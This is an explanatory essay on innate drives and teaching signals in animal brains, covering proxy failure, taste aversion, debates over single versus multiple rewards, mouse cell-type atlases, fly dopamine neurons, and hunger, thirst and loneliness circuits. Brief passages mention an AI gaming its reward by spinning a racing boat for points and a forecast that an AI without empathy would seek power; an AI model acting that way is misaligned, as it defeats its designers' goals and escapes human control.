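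*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, fearing plague, paid people for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Soon live rats without tails were running around the city, and some people had started breeding rats for the money. When the programme ended, they let the rats go.

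John and colleagues use the broader term proxy failure, because it can happen without anyone cheating. If a system reinforces whatever scores well on an imperfect proxy, it will also reinforce things that score well without serving the goal. They argue that this can happen in the brain when food tastes sweet but isn't nutritious. The failure may be only partial, and they expect it to grow when nothing counterbalances it.

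Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, replied that having many goals is a central defence against proxy failure. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and people add a huge variety of learned goals and make up new ones when the old ones are frustrated. Each goal is a different proxy for fitness, and together they are a better guide than any one alone, as long as they stay in balance. On this view, addiction and rumination are cases of getting stuck on one goal. Their short commentary does not test this claim about the brain with a model or an experiment.

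A simple example shows when a second proxy helps. Suppose an animal chooses between berries, which score 3 for sweetness and 3 on a slower internal sensor for energy, and an artificially sweetened pellet, which scores 5 for sweetness and 0 for energy. An animal rewarded for sweetness alone eats the pellet. If it adds the two scores, the berries win by 6 to 5, because the sweetener does not trigger the energy sensor. Now replace the energy sensor with a drive for soft textures, on which the berries score 3 and the pellet 5. The pellet wins by 10 to 6, a bigger margin than with sweetness alone. The second proxy makes the choice worse here because both proxies overrate the pellet.

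Even an independent proxy can be outweighed if the first has no upper limit. A pellet that scored 7 for sweetness and zero for energy would outscore the berries by 7 to 6. If sweetness were capped at 4, the berries would score higher again. Hunger and thirst have something like this cap, because eating and drinking become less rewarding as the need goes away. This may be the best argument for Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' view that the pool of goals has to change as well as being diverse. A drive that never fades, such as one for money, would have no such limit.

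The weights also matter, because adding a useful second drive at the wrong strength can do harm. In the world with food and water, only a narrow range of thirst penalties beat the best reward that ignored thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Other reward functions kept the animals well watered but made water so attractive that they did not eat often enough.

It can also be hard to tell in advance which proxies share a loophole. When Gruaz and colleagues recorded all six curiosity signals in an agent that moved at random, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 while the agent was learning. The two signals looked nearly interchangeable, but only surprise kept agents in the random room.

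Addictive drugs suggest that many drives may share a weakness. Cocaine raises dopamine levels directly, whatever the animal's senses detect. If hunger, thirst and the need for company all teach the animal through dopamine, the drug bypasses all of them at once, however diverse they are. In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, a response to their commentators, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) described quite a few of the proposals they received as "viable solutions or at least mitigation strategies". Diverse drives are better described as a mitigation strategy than as a solution.

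### Why rats blame the taste

Nausea is a good check on sweetness because it depends on different evidence. A poisonous berry can taste good, but it can't easily avoid detection in the gut. But the check only works if the animal links its illness to the right cause, which is hard because it has seen, heard and smelled many other things between eating and feeling sick.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966) that rats have a strong bias in which cues they associate with illness or pain. Thirsty rats drank sweetened water from a spout that set off a flash of light and a click whenever they licked it. The experimenters made some rats ill, with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others electric shocks. They then tested the taste separately from the light and sound. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but kept drinking plain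 water that came with the flash and click. The shocked rats avoided the plain water with the flash and click but kept drinking the sweet water.

The crossed pattern means that the brain treats the two kinds of harm differently when it learns. If both had sent the same "that was bad" signal to one learner, the rats should have come to avoid the same cues in both cases. Tastes being more noticeable would not explain the pattern either, because then the shocked rats should have avoided the taste too. In Byrnes's terms, the brain could have one thought assessor for nausea that gets most of its input from taste, and another for pain that gets more from sight and sound.

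Gemberling and Domjan found in *Selective associations in one-day-old rats* (1982) that day-old rats already connected illness with tastes and shocks with textures. Adult rats might have learned from experience that bad food makes them sick, but that is hard to argue for rats this young. The bias also varies between species to suit how they feed. Wilcoxon, Dragoin and Kral found in *Illness-induced aversions in rat and quail* (1971) that quail, which find food by sight, relied more on the colour of water than on its taste when they became ill.

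As with hunger and thirst, the brain could still combine nausea and pain on one scale when the rat decides what to do. But it would need more than one steering signal to tell which kind of harm had occurred. This would be true even if, as a defender of a single reward could argue, the difference lies in the wiring, which limits the cues each kind of harm can affect.

### The case for fewer drives

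In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving to maximise a single reward. Their example is a squirrel that tries to get as much food as possible. To do this well, it must recognise good nuts, climb, remember where it buried the nuts and perhaps mislead other squirrels about where they are. It doesn't need a separate reward for memory or deception, because each ability helps it get food.

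The title *Reward is enough* seems to contradict everything above, but Singh also helped to develop the theory of optimal rewards, and the two positions are mostly compatible. *Reward is enough* allows the single number to have many ingredients and does not require it to be fitness. It also gives no guarantee about how quickly abilities will emerge, which is a problem for a bird that lives for two years. The disagreement is over how much a simple reward can do in practice. The bird rewarded only for eating ate one worm in 10,000 steps, which is evidence against relying on simple rewards for limited learners. The bird that could plan eight steps ahead is evidence for relying on them when the learner is good enough. Byrnes's songbird, which would rather forage than practise, is another case where one reward fails an inexperienced learner.

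Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-inspired AI, accepts that people have several drives but thinks only a few general ones matter much. In an online discussion with Byrnes, he argued that curiosity, altruism and empowerment explain most of human motivation. Empowerment measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. If four actions reliably lead to four different places, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment, and if they all lead to the same place, it has none. Cannell regards hunger, thirst and pain as secondary because they stop mattering once satisfied and so provide too little training for a whole brain. He thinks empowerment explains why children play, why people quickly learn to want money, and why they seek status, which is a form of influence over others.

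Byrnes agreed that curiosity is essential but argued that it isn't enough. A curious agent could spend its life studying the pattern of pebbles on a beach, or running a simple program in its head that produces endlessly complicated output. He thinks people also need an innate drive to pay attention to other people, which may depend on brainstem circuits that respond to faces and speech. Cannell replied that babies hear speech all day and would learn it without such a drive. He also argued that empowerment would keep an agent from getting stuck on useless patterns, because patterns in one's head give no control over the world.

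In Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, information gain got agents out of the random room only because there was a limit to what they could learn about it, and Byrnes's endless program has no such limit. Empowerment did badly in every world. An agent that has never visited a place assumes that all its actions there are equally likely to lead anywhere, so it calculates that it would have no control there and stays where it is. That is a serious problem for empowerment as a newborn's only drive, but less of one for Cannell, who treats empowerment and curiosity as closely related and says he is unsure which is the better model of human learning. Gruaz and colleagues also point out that empowerment was originally meant for agents that already know how their world works.

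Byrnes thinks an innate drive for status makes people want power, not the reverse. He notes that other social animals, such as a bird called the Arabian babbler, have similar hierarchies. He also believes that eye contact and disgust have their own innate circuits, though he is open to two or three circuits explaining most of human social emotion, with hundreds of others adding only details. In that case, he and Cannell would be closer on the number of important drives than their theories suggest. But taste aversion is hard to derive from curiosity, altruism or empowerment, so Cannell's short list describes what people spend their lives doing better than it describes the signals that train them.

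They agree on what may be the most important point for AI, that a machine could be curious, capable and inventive without any circuitry for empathy, so its designers would have to add it deliberately. Cannell expects empathy to be more fragile than the general drives because it depends on the machine's learned understanding of other minds, and he thinks it may be hard to maintain as the machine becomes more capable. If its designers get the balance wrong, he expects the machine to end up simply seeking power.

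## What cell types and wiring show

Byrnes expects many innate drives, and Cannell expects few. More drives should require more hardwired circuitry, which evolution would have to build from particular kinds of neurons in particular places. Neuroscientists can now look for that circuitry by counting the kinds of neurons in each part of the brain.

### Counting kinds of neurons

Almost every cell in a mouse has the same genes, but neurons in the hypothalamus and the cortex use different selections of them. An active gene produces RNA copies of itself, so a cell's RNA shows which genes it is using. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, cut mouse brains into small pieces, loosened the cells with an enzyme and read the RNA of about 7 million of them, one cell at a time. They discarded some 3 million readings that came from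 damaged cells or mixed the RNA of more than one cell. A computer then grouped the remaining cells into clusters with similar gene activity. To locate each cluster in the brain, the researchers took thin slices of another brain, measured the RNA of 500 genes that help distinguish the clusters, and matched each cell to the cluster it most resembled.

They ended up with 5,322 clusters, of which 5,205 are neurons. They also sorted the clusters into broader subclasses, 315 of them neuronal, and into a few large groups that overlap slightly:

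| Group of neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and pallidum | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and nearby parts of the amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and its neighbour, the habenula | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
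| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

The two groups from the midbrain and hindbrain have 2,471 clusters, nearly half the total. The cortex and hippocampus have at most 1,568, which assumes that every cluster in the top two rows occurs there. Yet they belong to a structure with 4 to 15 times the volume of each of the other major parts of the mouse brain, and they supplied far more of the cells. Few neuroscientists expected the midbrain and hindbrain to have more clusters. In 2004 Richard Masland, who had classified the cells of the retina, estimated that the cortex alone might have as many as 1,000 cell types.

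Two problems could have distorted the count. Neurons from the midbrain and hindbrain often break when researchers separate them, so Yao and colleagues may have missed some types there. To compensate, they sorted the messy data from those regions more finely, and they warn that some clusters may not be true cell types. Clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble one another more than clusters in the cortex do, so a stricter standard might merge many of them. But the same imbalance appears among the subclasses. The midbrain and hindbrain groups contain 159 of the 315 subclasses, while the excitatory neurons of the cortex and neighbouring regions make up 38.

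Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, made a separate count from the nuclei of 4.4 million cells. They kept splitting groups of cells until they could no longer find at least three marker genes to tell the halves apart. This gave 4,998 clusters, with the greatest diversity in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus, then the pons and medulla, which are parts of the hindbrain.

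A third study, *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), is less independent because the researchers assigned their cells to the clusters that Yao and colleagues had defined. But they also counted the subclasses among each cell's 50 nearest neighbours, and found more subclasses in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus than elsewhere. Different kinds of neurons are therefore mixed together in these regions, not only separated into small areas of one kind each.

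The human brain seems to follow the same pattern. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* lists 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, based on more than three million cell nuclei from three deceased donors. According to Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023), the brainstem and hypothalamus had many more types of neurons than the cortex.

### Copying modules or adding types

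In the preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) use these data to argue for Byrnes's division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Both worked on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues. For each region of the mouse brain, they plotted the number of cell types in that atlas against the number of neurons, which they took from another source. The number of types rises much more slowly than the number of neurons in the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, but they report that it rises faster in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum.

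They describe both patterns as power laws:

number of types = constant × (number of neurons)^exponent

A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if the exponent were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if it were 1.2.

Chen and Macosko's explanation is that a general-purpose learner can grow by copying the same module, much as engineers enlarge a neural network without rewriting its code. They compare the steering subsystem to business software, where programmers must write each tax rule separately. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the medulla to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while accounting for breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. An animal cannot safely learn this by trial and error, so its genes must specify the circuit.

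The plot compares regions of one species, so it is weaker evidence about growth than the phrase "scaling laws" suggests. To find out how a subsystem grows, researchers would have to compare the same region across species. Chen and Macosko have such evidence for the cortex. The human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years, mainly because the cells that produce neurons multiplied more. For the steering subsystem, they cite a finding that the midbrain has gained new cell types in recent evolution. Yao and colleagues instead suspect that the lower parts of the brain, which keep the animal alive, have many specialised types because they are ancient, and that these types have changed little while types in the upper parts have diversified faster. The mouse atlases alone are not enough to tell which history is right.

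A small number of cell types does not prove that a region learns from scratch. The thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, has few types in the atlas by Yao and colleagues, yet Chen and Macosko do not include it in their learning subsystem. A cortex with few types could also hold innate knowledge in the pattern of connections between its neurons. That pattern is harder to specify when the neurons are alike, because growing fibres need some chemical difference to find the right partners. The data therefore favour a cortex that learns from scratch, but do not rule out one that is partly prewired.

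Byrnes inspired Chen and Macosko's idea of two subsystems and helped them during the writing, so their interpretation is not independent support for his theory. The finding they were interpreting does provide some independent support. Yao and colleagues used their own data to reach a similar division, between survival functions in the lower part of the brain and adaptive functions in the upper part.

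### Why a cell type is not a signal

Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem the brain's reward function, but their best example, a circuit for swallowing, does not fit that description because it produces a movement and need not teach the animal anything. *A spatially-resolved transcriptional atlas of the murine dorsal pons at single-cell resolution* reports over 120 subtypes of neurons in one small part of the mouse brainstem, an area that includes a nucleus that controls the bladder and another that helps control breathing. Some neurons in the hypothalamus make the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys save water. A brain might need thousands of cell types for jobs like these and still have only a few rewards.

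Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. Some cell types therefore serve drives, but the atlases cannot show what fraction do.

Differences in gene activity also reflect a neuron's history. Yao and colleagues found that the genes that best distinguish neurons are those for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off and lay out the regions of the brain in the embryo. Using only these genes, a computer assigned cells to the right subclass 94% of the time, compared with 98% using all the marker genes. Neurons that send the same signal could still fall into different clusters because they formed in different places, while neurons in the same cluster could send different signals because they receive different inputs. *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological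 cell type densities* (Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues, 2026) combined gene activity with the shapes and electrical behaviour of neurons, which earlier atlases had not done, but it mapped the density of each type and not its connections.

The number of dopamine cell types matters most here because dopamine neurons carry the best-understood teaching signals, but it is also one of the least settled counts. Yao and colleagues found 67 clusters of dopamine neurons, 39 of them in a single midbrain subclass, while Langlieb and colleagues found 13 in the whole brain. Although the two studies used different methods, their totals for all cell types differ by only about 6%.

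At the end of the preprint, Chen and Macosko suggest that AI alignment may be hard partly because engineers train powerful learners without anything like the brain's elaborate reward function, in which many opposing drives check one another. Cell counts cannot support this, since they do not show how the drives combine. Chen and Macosko also compare the way refined sugar, addictive drugs and social media exploit human drives to an AI that learned to spin a racing boat in circles to collect points. But if people have this elaborate reward function, it has not protected them from the same kind of failure.

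### Twenty kinds of dopamine neuron in a fly

To count teaching signals, we need to know what drives each teaching neuron and where its output goes. The clearest example is the fruit fly's mushroom body, the main centre of associative learning in insects. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) analyses the mushroom body's connectome, a map of the connections between neurons made from electron microscope images.

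In each half of the fly's brain, about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells represent what the fly senses, mostly smells. A Kenyon cell fires only when several of its roughly six inputs are active together, so any one smell activates a small percentage of the cells. Their fibres run side by side through 15 compartments. Each compartment has its own output neurons, which push the fly towards or away from things, and its own supply of dopamine. When dopamine arrives in a compartment while a Kenyon cell is active, the cell's connection to the output neurons there usually weakens.

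Suppose a smell drives a fly's approach and avoidance outputs at a strength of 10 each, so the fly is indifferent. The fly then gets an electric shock while smelling it, and dopamine in the approach compartment cuts the approach output to 5. The next time, the avoidance output is stronger, so the fly avoids the smell. If the fly later finds sugar with the same smell, dopamine in the avoidance compartment can cut the avoidance output to 5 as well. The fly is indifferent again, but it now has a bad memory and a good memory of the smell, stored in different compartments.

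According to *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic*, 20 types of dopamine neuron supply the fly's mushroom body, and each type sends fibres to only one or two compartments. Li and colleagues describe how various types respond to reward or punishment, novelty or familiarity, the presence of a smell, and how active the fly is. The types also follow different learning rules, in some cases because they release a second chemical along with dopamine. Mouse dopamine neurons may vary in a similar way, since 35 of the 39 dopamine clusters in the midbrain subclass have genes for releasing glutamate, GABA or both. In fly larvae, *A pair of dopaminergic neurons DAN-c1 mediate Drosophila larval aversive olfactory learning* traces learning to avoid a smell to a single pair of dopamine neurons, out of about 21 on each side of the brain.

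The twenty types may carry fewer than twenty independent signals. Li and colleagues traced the inputs to all 158 dopamine neurons of the mushroom body and found groups that share inputs, which would make their signals rise and fall together. About 3,200 neurons connect to these dopamine neurons if a connection is defined as at least five synapses, the contact points between neurons. A typical dopamine neuron has 31 input neurons at that threshold but only 6 at a threshold of ten synapses, so the threshold affects how separate the inputs look.

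The output neurons also connect back to the dopamine neurons, so what the fly has already learned can change later teaching signals. Hardwired circuits alone therefore do not determine those signals. This influence of past learning is necessary if dopamine signals a reward prediction error.

The fly's compartments learn separately, but their output neurons converge on the same targets and on one another. This resembles the simulated agents of Dulberg and colleagues, which also have separate learners. The fly's circuit is less tidy, though, because some output neurons connect directly to the neurons that control movement, and compartments can influence one another's dopamine. Li and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand how memories in many compartments combine to produce coherent behaviour.

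Their map covered only part of one female fly's brain, so they had to use other images to identify neurons whose fibres left the mapped region. Marblestone wrote in Asterisk that there is now a wiring map of the whole fly brain, and he sees the mushroom body as a sign that training many assessors is an ancient arrangement. The wiring supports the idea that there are many teachers, but it does not show what a neuron signals. Researchers have to learn that by recording from the neuron or stimulating it. Some dopamine neurons also do not teach the mushroom body. *Dopamine modulation of sensory processing and adaptive behavior in flies* describes some elsewhere in the brain that affect reproductive behaviour.

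### What would settle the count in a mouse

A similar map in a mouse would have to show which neurons drive each dopamine neuron and which patch of striatum, cortex or amygdala it reaches. If one reward teaches the whole brain, dopamine neurons with different targets should receive much the same mixture of inputs. If there are many teaching signals, the neurons should fall into groups with their own inputs and targets, and the number of groups would be a first estimate of the number of signals.

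Byrnes's theory implies, more specifically, that the brain should contain loops between the striatum and the hypothalamus or brainstem, since the signal that a thought assessor predicts also trains it. In each loop, a patch of striatum would send its output to a particular circuit and receive its training signal from the same circuit, directly or through a few other neurons. Hundreds of separate loops would be strong evidence for his theory, while a handful would fit Cannell's view better.

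The map would need to cover more than dopamine. Li and colleagues point out that the cerebellum is built much like the mushroom body, with climbing fibres delivering teaching signals to separate zones. Those signals might represent errors in movement, which would make them steering signals but not rewards. The size of the job is also daunting, since the atlases' figures imply that a mouse has roughly 60 million neurons, more than 2,500 times as many as in the map Li and colleagues used.

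Even a complete wiring map would leave out some signals. Many neurons release neuropeptides, small proteins that can drift beyond a synapse and act on any nearby neuron with the right receptor. Langlieb and colleagues found that 81% of the cell types they identified make at least one neuropeptide and 92% have receptors for more than three. Researchers would have to combine the wiring map with the gene atlases to trace these signals.

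The atlases also allow a more direct test. For 93% of their clusters, Langlieb and colleagues found a small set of genes, typically three, that distinguishes the cluster from all the others. Researchers could use these genes to build tools that switch on one type of neuron at a time, and see whether the mouse learns anything. If the neurons carry a teaching signal, the mouse should return to the place where they were switched on, or avoid it, whereas neurons that only produce swallowing would make it swallow without changing where it goes.

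## Experiments that switch innate drives on and off

Neuroscientists have already switched a handful of innate drives on and off by controlling specific types of neuron with light or drugs. To use light, they give one type of neuron the gene for a light-sensitive channel, either by injecting a virus or by breeding genetically engineered mice. Those neurons then fire whenever light reaches them through a fibre in the brain. To use a drug, they give the neurons an artificial receptor instead. Injecting the drug then excites or silences those neurons and has little effect on others.

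To test whether the neurons' activity causes learning, experimenters pair it with a place, a flavour or a lever, and later check, with the light off, whether the mouse's preferences have changed. This check matters because a mouse that leaves a chamber only while the light is on may dislike the feeling without having learned to avoid the chamber.

### Why hunger can be both unpleasant and rewarding

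The best-studied drive neurons are AgRP neurons, which are at the base of the hypothalamus and are named after a protein they make. Fasting makes them fire more. When experimenters switch them on, well-fed mice eat as if starving and, according to *From Reductionism Toward Integration*, burn less energy.

*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice avoided the activation of these neurons and came to prefer flavours and places that accompanied their silencing. Recordings from deep in the brain showed that the neurons quickly became less active when a mouse encountered cues for food. On this evidence, hunger works like an alarm, and a mouse learns to like whatever turns it off. Psychologists proposed this idea, called drive reduction, in the 1940s. It is close to Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward as a drop in the body's distance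 from its set points.

But AgRP neurons stop firing too early for their ongoing activity to explain eating. The sight and smell of food silence them within seconds, often before the mouse has taken a bite. If they promoted eating only while firing, a hungry mouse would lose its appetite as soon as it found food.

In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) found that the effect of hunger neurons outlasts their firing. They used light to stimulate the neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food available, then switched off the light and brought food. The mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of light raised the amount they ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect levelled off after about 30 minutes of light, and waiting another 30 minutes before bringing the food weakened it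 only modestly. The mice would also work for food after the light went off. When each pellet required more lever presses than the last, they pressed the food lever 223 times on average, and a lever that did nothing 28 times.

The stimulation also changed which foods the mice liked. Chen and colleagues offered them strawberry and orange gels and noted which one each mouse ate less of. On each of the next four days, they stimulated the neurons for half an hour before offering that gel, but not before offering the other. Afterwards the mice preferred the gel they had originally liked less. Neither gel contained any calories, so nutrition can't explain the change. In another experiment, stimulating the neurons once before a meal of new pellets made mice eat more of those pellets on later days, without further stimulation. The extra appetite disappeared after the mice spent a night with the pellets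 in their home cage.

These results seem to contradict the 2015 experiments, but the timing differed. Mice avoided what they experienced while the neurons were active, and came to like the food they ate afterwards.

To find out whether the activity was rewarding in itself, Chen and colleagues gave mice a lever that used light to switch on their own AgRP neurons for five seconds. Mice that had practised with food in the cage pressed it eagerly, and kept pressing it in a later test without food. Mice that had practised without food pressed it no more than mice whose neurons did not respond to light. The neurons' activity was therefore rewarding only to mice that had learned to associate it with eating. Mice also would not press a lever to switch the neurons off, which is surprising if hunger is strongly unpleasant. The unpleasantness may be too weak or too slow to teach a mouse to use a lever.

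Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found a likely reason hunger makes food more rewarding. They activated AgRP neurons in mice with a drug and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. Average dopamine levels did not rise while there was no food, but when food appeared, the dopamine response was much larger than usual. The response to cocaine shrank, and the response to a plastic laboratory tube may have shrunk too. The response to chocolate-flavoured pellets was modest on the first day and much larger on the second, so the neurons seem to amplify what a mouse has already learned about a food.

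The early dopamine response affected how much the mice ate. Silencing their dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived reduced how much they ate over the next half hour, but silencing them between the tenth and fifteenth minutes made no difference. When Bacharach and colleagues silenced the neurons only as a mouse approached the food, it approached just as often but ate less.

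Their explanation is that hunger is unpleasant in itself but makes eating much more rewarding. This accounts well for the results with gels and levers, but it is less clear how the unpleasantness teaches a mouse to avoid a place. When no food was available, stimulating the neurons made brief bursts of dopamine slightly more frequent, the opposite of the effect expected from a punishment, so the aversion may depend on some other signal.

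### Thirst

Thirst depends partly on the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that can monitor the concentration of the blood because it lacks the barrier that protects most of the brain from substances in the blood. When Chen and colleagues stimulated neurons there in mice that were not thirsty but had access to water, the mice licked the water spout 508 times on average, compared with 3 times without stimulation. But an hour of stimulation before the water arrived did not change how much they drank. Thirst neurons therefore seem to promote drinking only while they are active or for a short time afterwards, whereas the effect of hunger neurons lasts for tens of minutes.

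In the 2015 experiments, activating thirst neurons also taught mice to avoid what accompanied the activity. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes stimulation of the subfornical organ as negatively reinforcing, meaning animals learn to do what ends it. Stimulating the median preoptic nucleus, which receives signals from the subfornical organ, also makes mice seek water.

Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* describes Stanford work by William Allen, Liqun Luo and colleagues that supports drive reduction, at least for thirst. According to *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, neurons in some areas fire in proportion to how unpleasant the thirst is. Drive reduction requires a signal like this, since a drink that relieves more thirst should be more rewarding.

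### Loneliness

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, studied how mice detect the absence of company. The team, in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, used adult females because males may fight or mate after isolation. They separated sisters that had shared a cage, housed them alone for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent interacting. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

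The researchers then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. Some neurons there, the isolation neurons, were active while a mouse was alone and fell silent soon after a companion arrived. Others, the reunion neurons, had the opposite pattern. About 80% of the reunion neurons release a chemical that inhibits other neurons, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so company can switch off the loneliness signal.

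Stimulating the isolation neurons made mice seek company even though they already lived in a group. Longer stimulation before a reunion led to more contact afterwards, so in this respect loneliness resembles hunger more than thirst. Mice avoided a chamber where light activated their isolation neurons and preferred one where it activated their reunion neurons. Because this test measured their choices in real time, it is better evidence that the first state feels bad and the second feels good than that either produces lasting learning.

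Liu and colleagues also shone the light on the isolation neurons' connections to particular regions. In the lateral habenula, which processes unpleasant events, the light made mice avoid the chamber but did not change how much they ate or socialised. In the arcuate nucleus, where AgRP neurons are found, it made them eat less but did not make them avoid the chamber. The unpleasantness of isolation and its effect on appetite therefore depend on separate connections, and the same neurons may drive behaviour through one connection and learning through another.

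The circuit relies heavily on touch. Mice separated from their sisters by a perforated divider for three days could still hear and smell them, but afterwards were as eager for contact as mice that had been completely alone. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth made them less eager, while running through a bare tunnel did not. The cloth tunnel also reduced the activity of more than 90% of the isolation neurons recorded.

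Soft touch is therefore a proxy for company, and cloth can partly satisfy a mouse's need for company. This shows that a circuit can meet a social need without detecting a social relationship. Harry Harlow had seen something similar in infant monkeys, which preferred clinging to a cloth substitute mother over a wire one. The proxy presumably works well in nature, where soft, warm things that press against a mouse are usually other mice.

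### Mating and flight

Marblestone's essay in Asterisk also mentions a hypothalamic circuit for mating that David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found. The circuit combines the animal's drive state with social contact to control whether it mates. Such a circuit could control when mating happens without teaching the animal anything, as the swallowing circuit does for swallowing. Activating it in a mouse with no partner present, then checking whether the mouse returns to the same place, would help show whether the circuit also teaches the animal.

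Flight is harder to test. A hardwired circuit in a mouse's superior colliculus makes it run from an expanding shadow. Marblestone thinks signals from this structure can also help construct rewards that teach the rest of the brain. But if experimenters switched on the escape circuit in one chamber, the mouse would run out whether or not it had learned anything. They would have to bring it back another day, without activating the circuit, and see whether it still avoided the chamber.

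### When drives conflict

A mouse with several needs might meet them in a fixed order, let them compete, or switch between them at random. In *Hunger-Driven Motivational State Competition*, Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016) used AgRP neurons to study how hunger ranks against other drives. According to Live Science's *Feel Controlled by Your Hunger?*, hunger outweighed fear, thirst and social needs.

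The mice that Richman and colleagues tested at two spouts alternated between runs of eating and runs of drinking, which suggests that drives don't follow a fixed order with hunger at the top. Across 22 sessions with 15 mice, the run lengths fitted a process in which a mouse has about a 6% chance of switching after each choice, which would make the average run about 16 choices long.

The chance of choosing water rose steadily as thirst increased relative to hunger, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next choice better than its needs did. To test whether thirst causes the switches, Richman and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The mice became more likely to switch to water but did not always switch, and some continued to choose water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. The relative strength of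 the competing needs therefore changes the odds of a switch, but the timing of each switch is partly random.

Richman and colleagues also found that about 20% of the recorded neurons fired differently depending on whether a mouse would go on to choose food or water, even in the second before each trial, when it could not know what smell was coming. These neurons were spread across many regions, and those in the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more information about the coming choice than those in the cortex. The choice therefore seems to involve a state of much of the brain, not only the neurons that detect hunger and thirst.

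This may also explain why hunger appeared to take priority in the other experiments. A mouse can choose food more often than water without always putting food first, and its choices will depend on how long it has gone without each. Fear can also override hunger. The introduction to *Parabrachial-to-parasubthalamic nucleus pathway mediates fear-induced suppression of feeding in male mice* lists predator smells, prolonged restraint, acute pain and frightening memories among the things that stop animals eating. Pauli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Parabrachial Ntsr1 neurons modulate food intake and anxiety*, found brainstem neurons that are activated by unpleasant events. Stimulating these neurons made mice eat less and become more anxious, and the researchers suggest that the neurons help mice stop eating in risky places. Loneliness can reduce eating as well, since isolated mice lost weight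 in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Starvation can change which drive prevails by weakening those that compete with hunger. AgRP neurons release a chemical messenger called neuropeptide Y, which increases hunger and reduces anxiety, according to *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation*. Both effects help an animal that must search for food in a dangerous place.

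Hunger can suppress pain in a similar way. According to Penn Today, this work began when Nicholas Betley, the first author of the 2015 study of hunger neurons, and his team noticed that hunger could reduce responses to long-lasting pain. In mice with inflammation, activating only the connections from AgRP neurons to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, reduced pain behaviour as effectively as hunger or painkillers did. The relay is well placed to affect pain. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* gives an estimate that in cats 6,000 neurons in the spinal cord connect to it, compared with 1,500 that connect to the thalamus, the better-known route for pain. Betley's team later found neurons in the relay that keep firing during lasting pain, even after its outward signs have faded. Hunger also affects itch, and the hungrier mice are, the less they scratch.

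These experiments suggest that hunger reduces the pain signal before the brain weighs pain against hunger. If drives competed only by adding to a common score, a hungry mouse with a sore paw would feel its pain in full but look for food anyway. If an AI's drives interacted as the mouse's do, its designers would have to worry that one drive could suppress another, as well as outweigh it.

### How far to trust the switches

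Experimenters usually make far more neurons fire together, and for longer, than would happen naturally. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, a drug activated AgRP neurons in well-fed mice. Their dopamine neurons then responded to a tone signalling food about one and a half times as strongly as those of mice that had fasted overnight. The drug made the mice hungry in some sense, but exaggerated at least one effect of ordinary hunger.

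Switching neurons off in an animal with a real need gives more convincing evidence than switching them on. When Bacharach and colleagues silenced AgRP neurons in hungry mice, the dopamine response to food fell sharply. When Liu and colleagues silenced isolation neurons in mice that had been alone, the mice sought less contact. Results from destroying AgRP neurons in adult mice are less consistent. According to *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*, this reduced eating in some experiments, sometimes so much that the mice stopped eating altogether, but not in others. The brain may have other ways to produce hunger.

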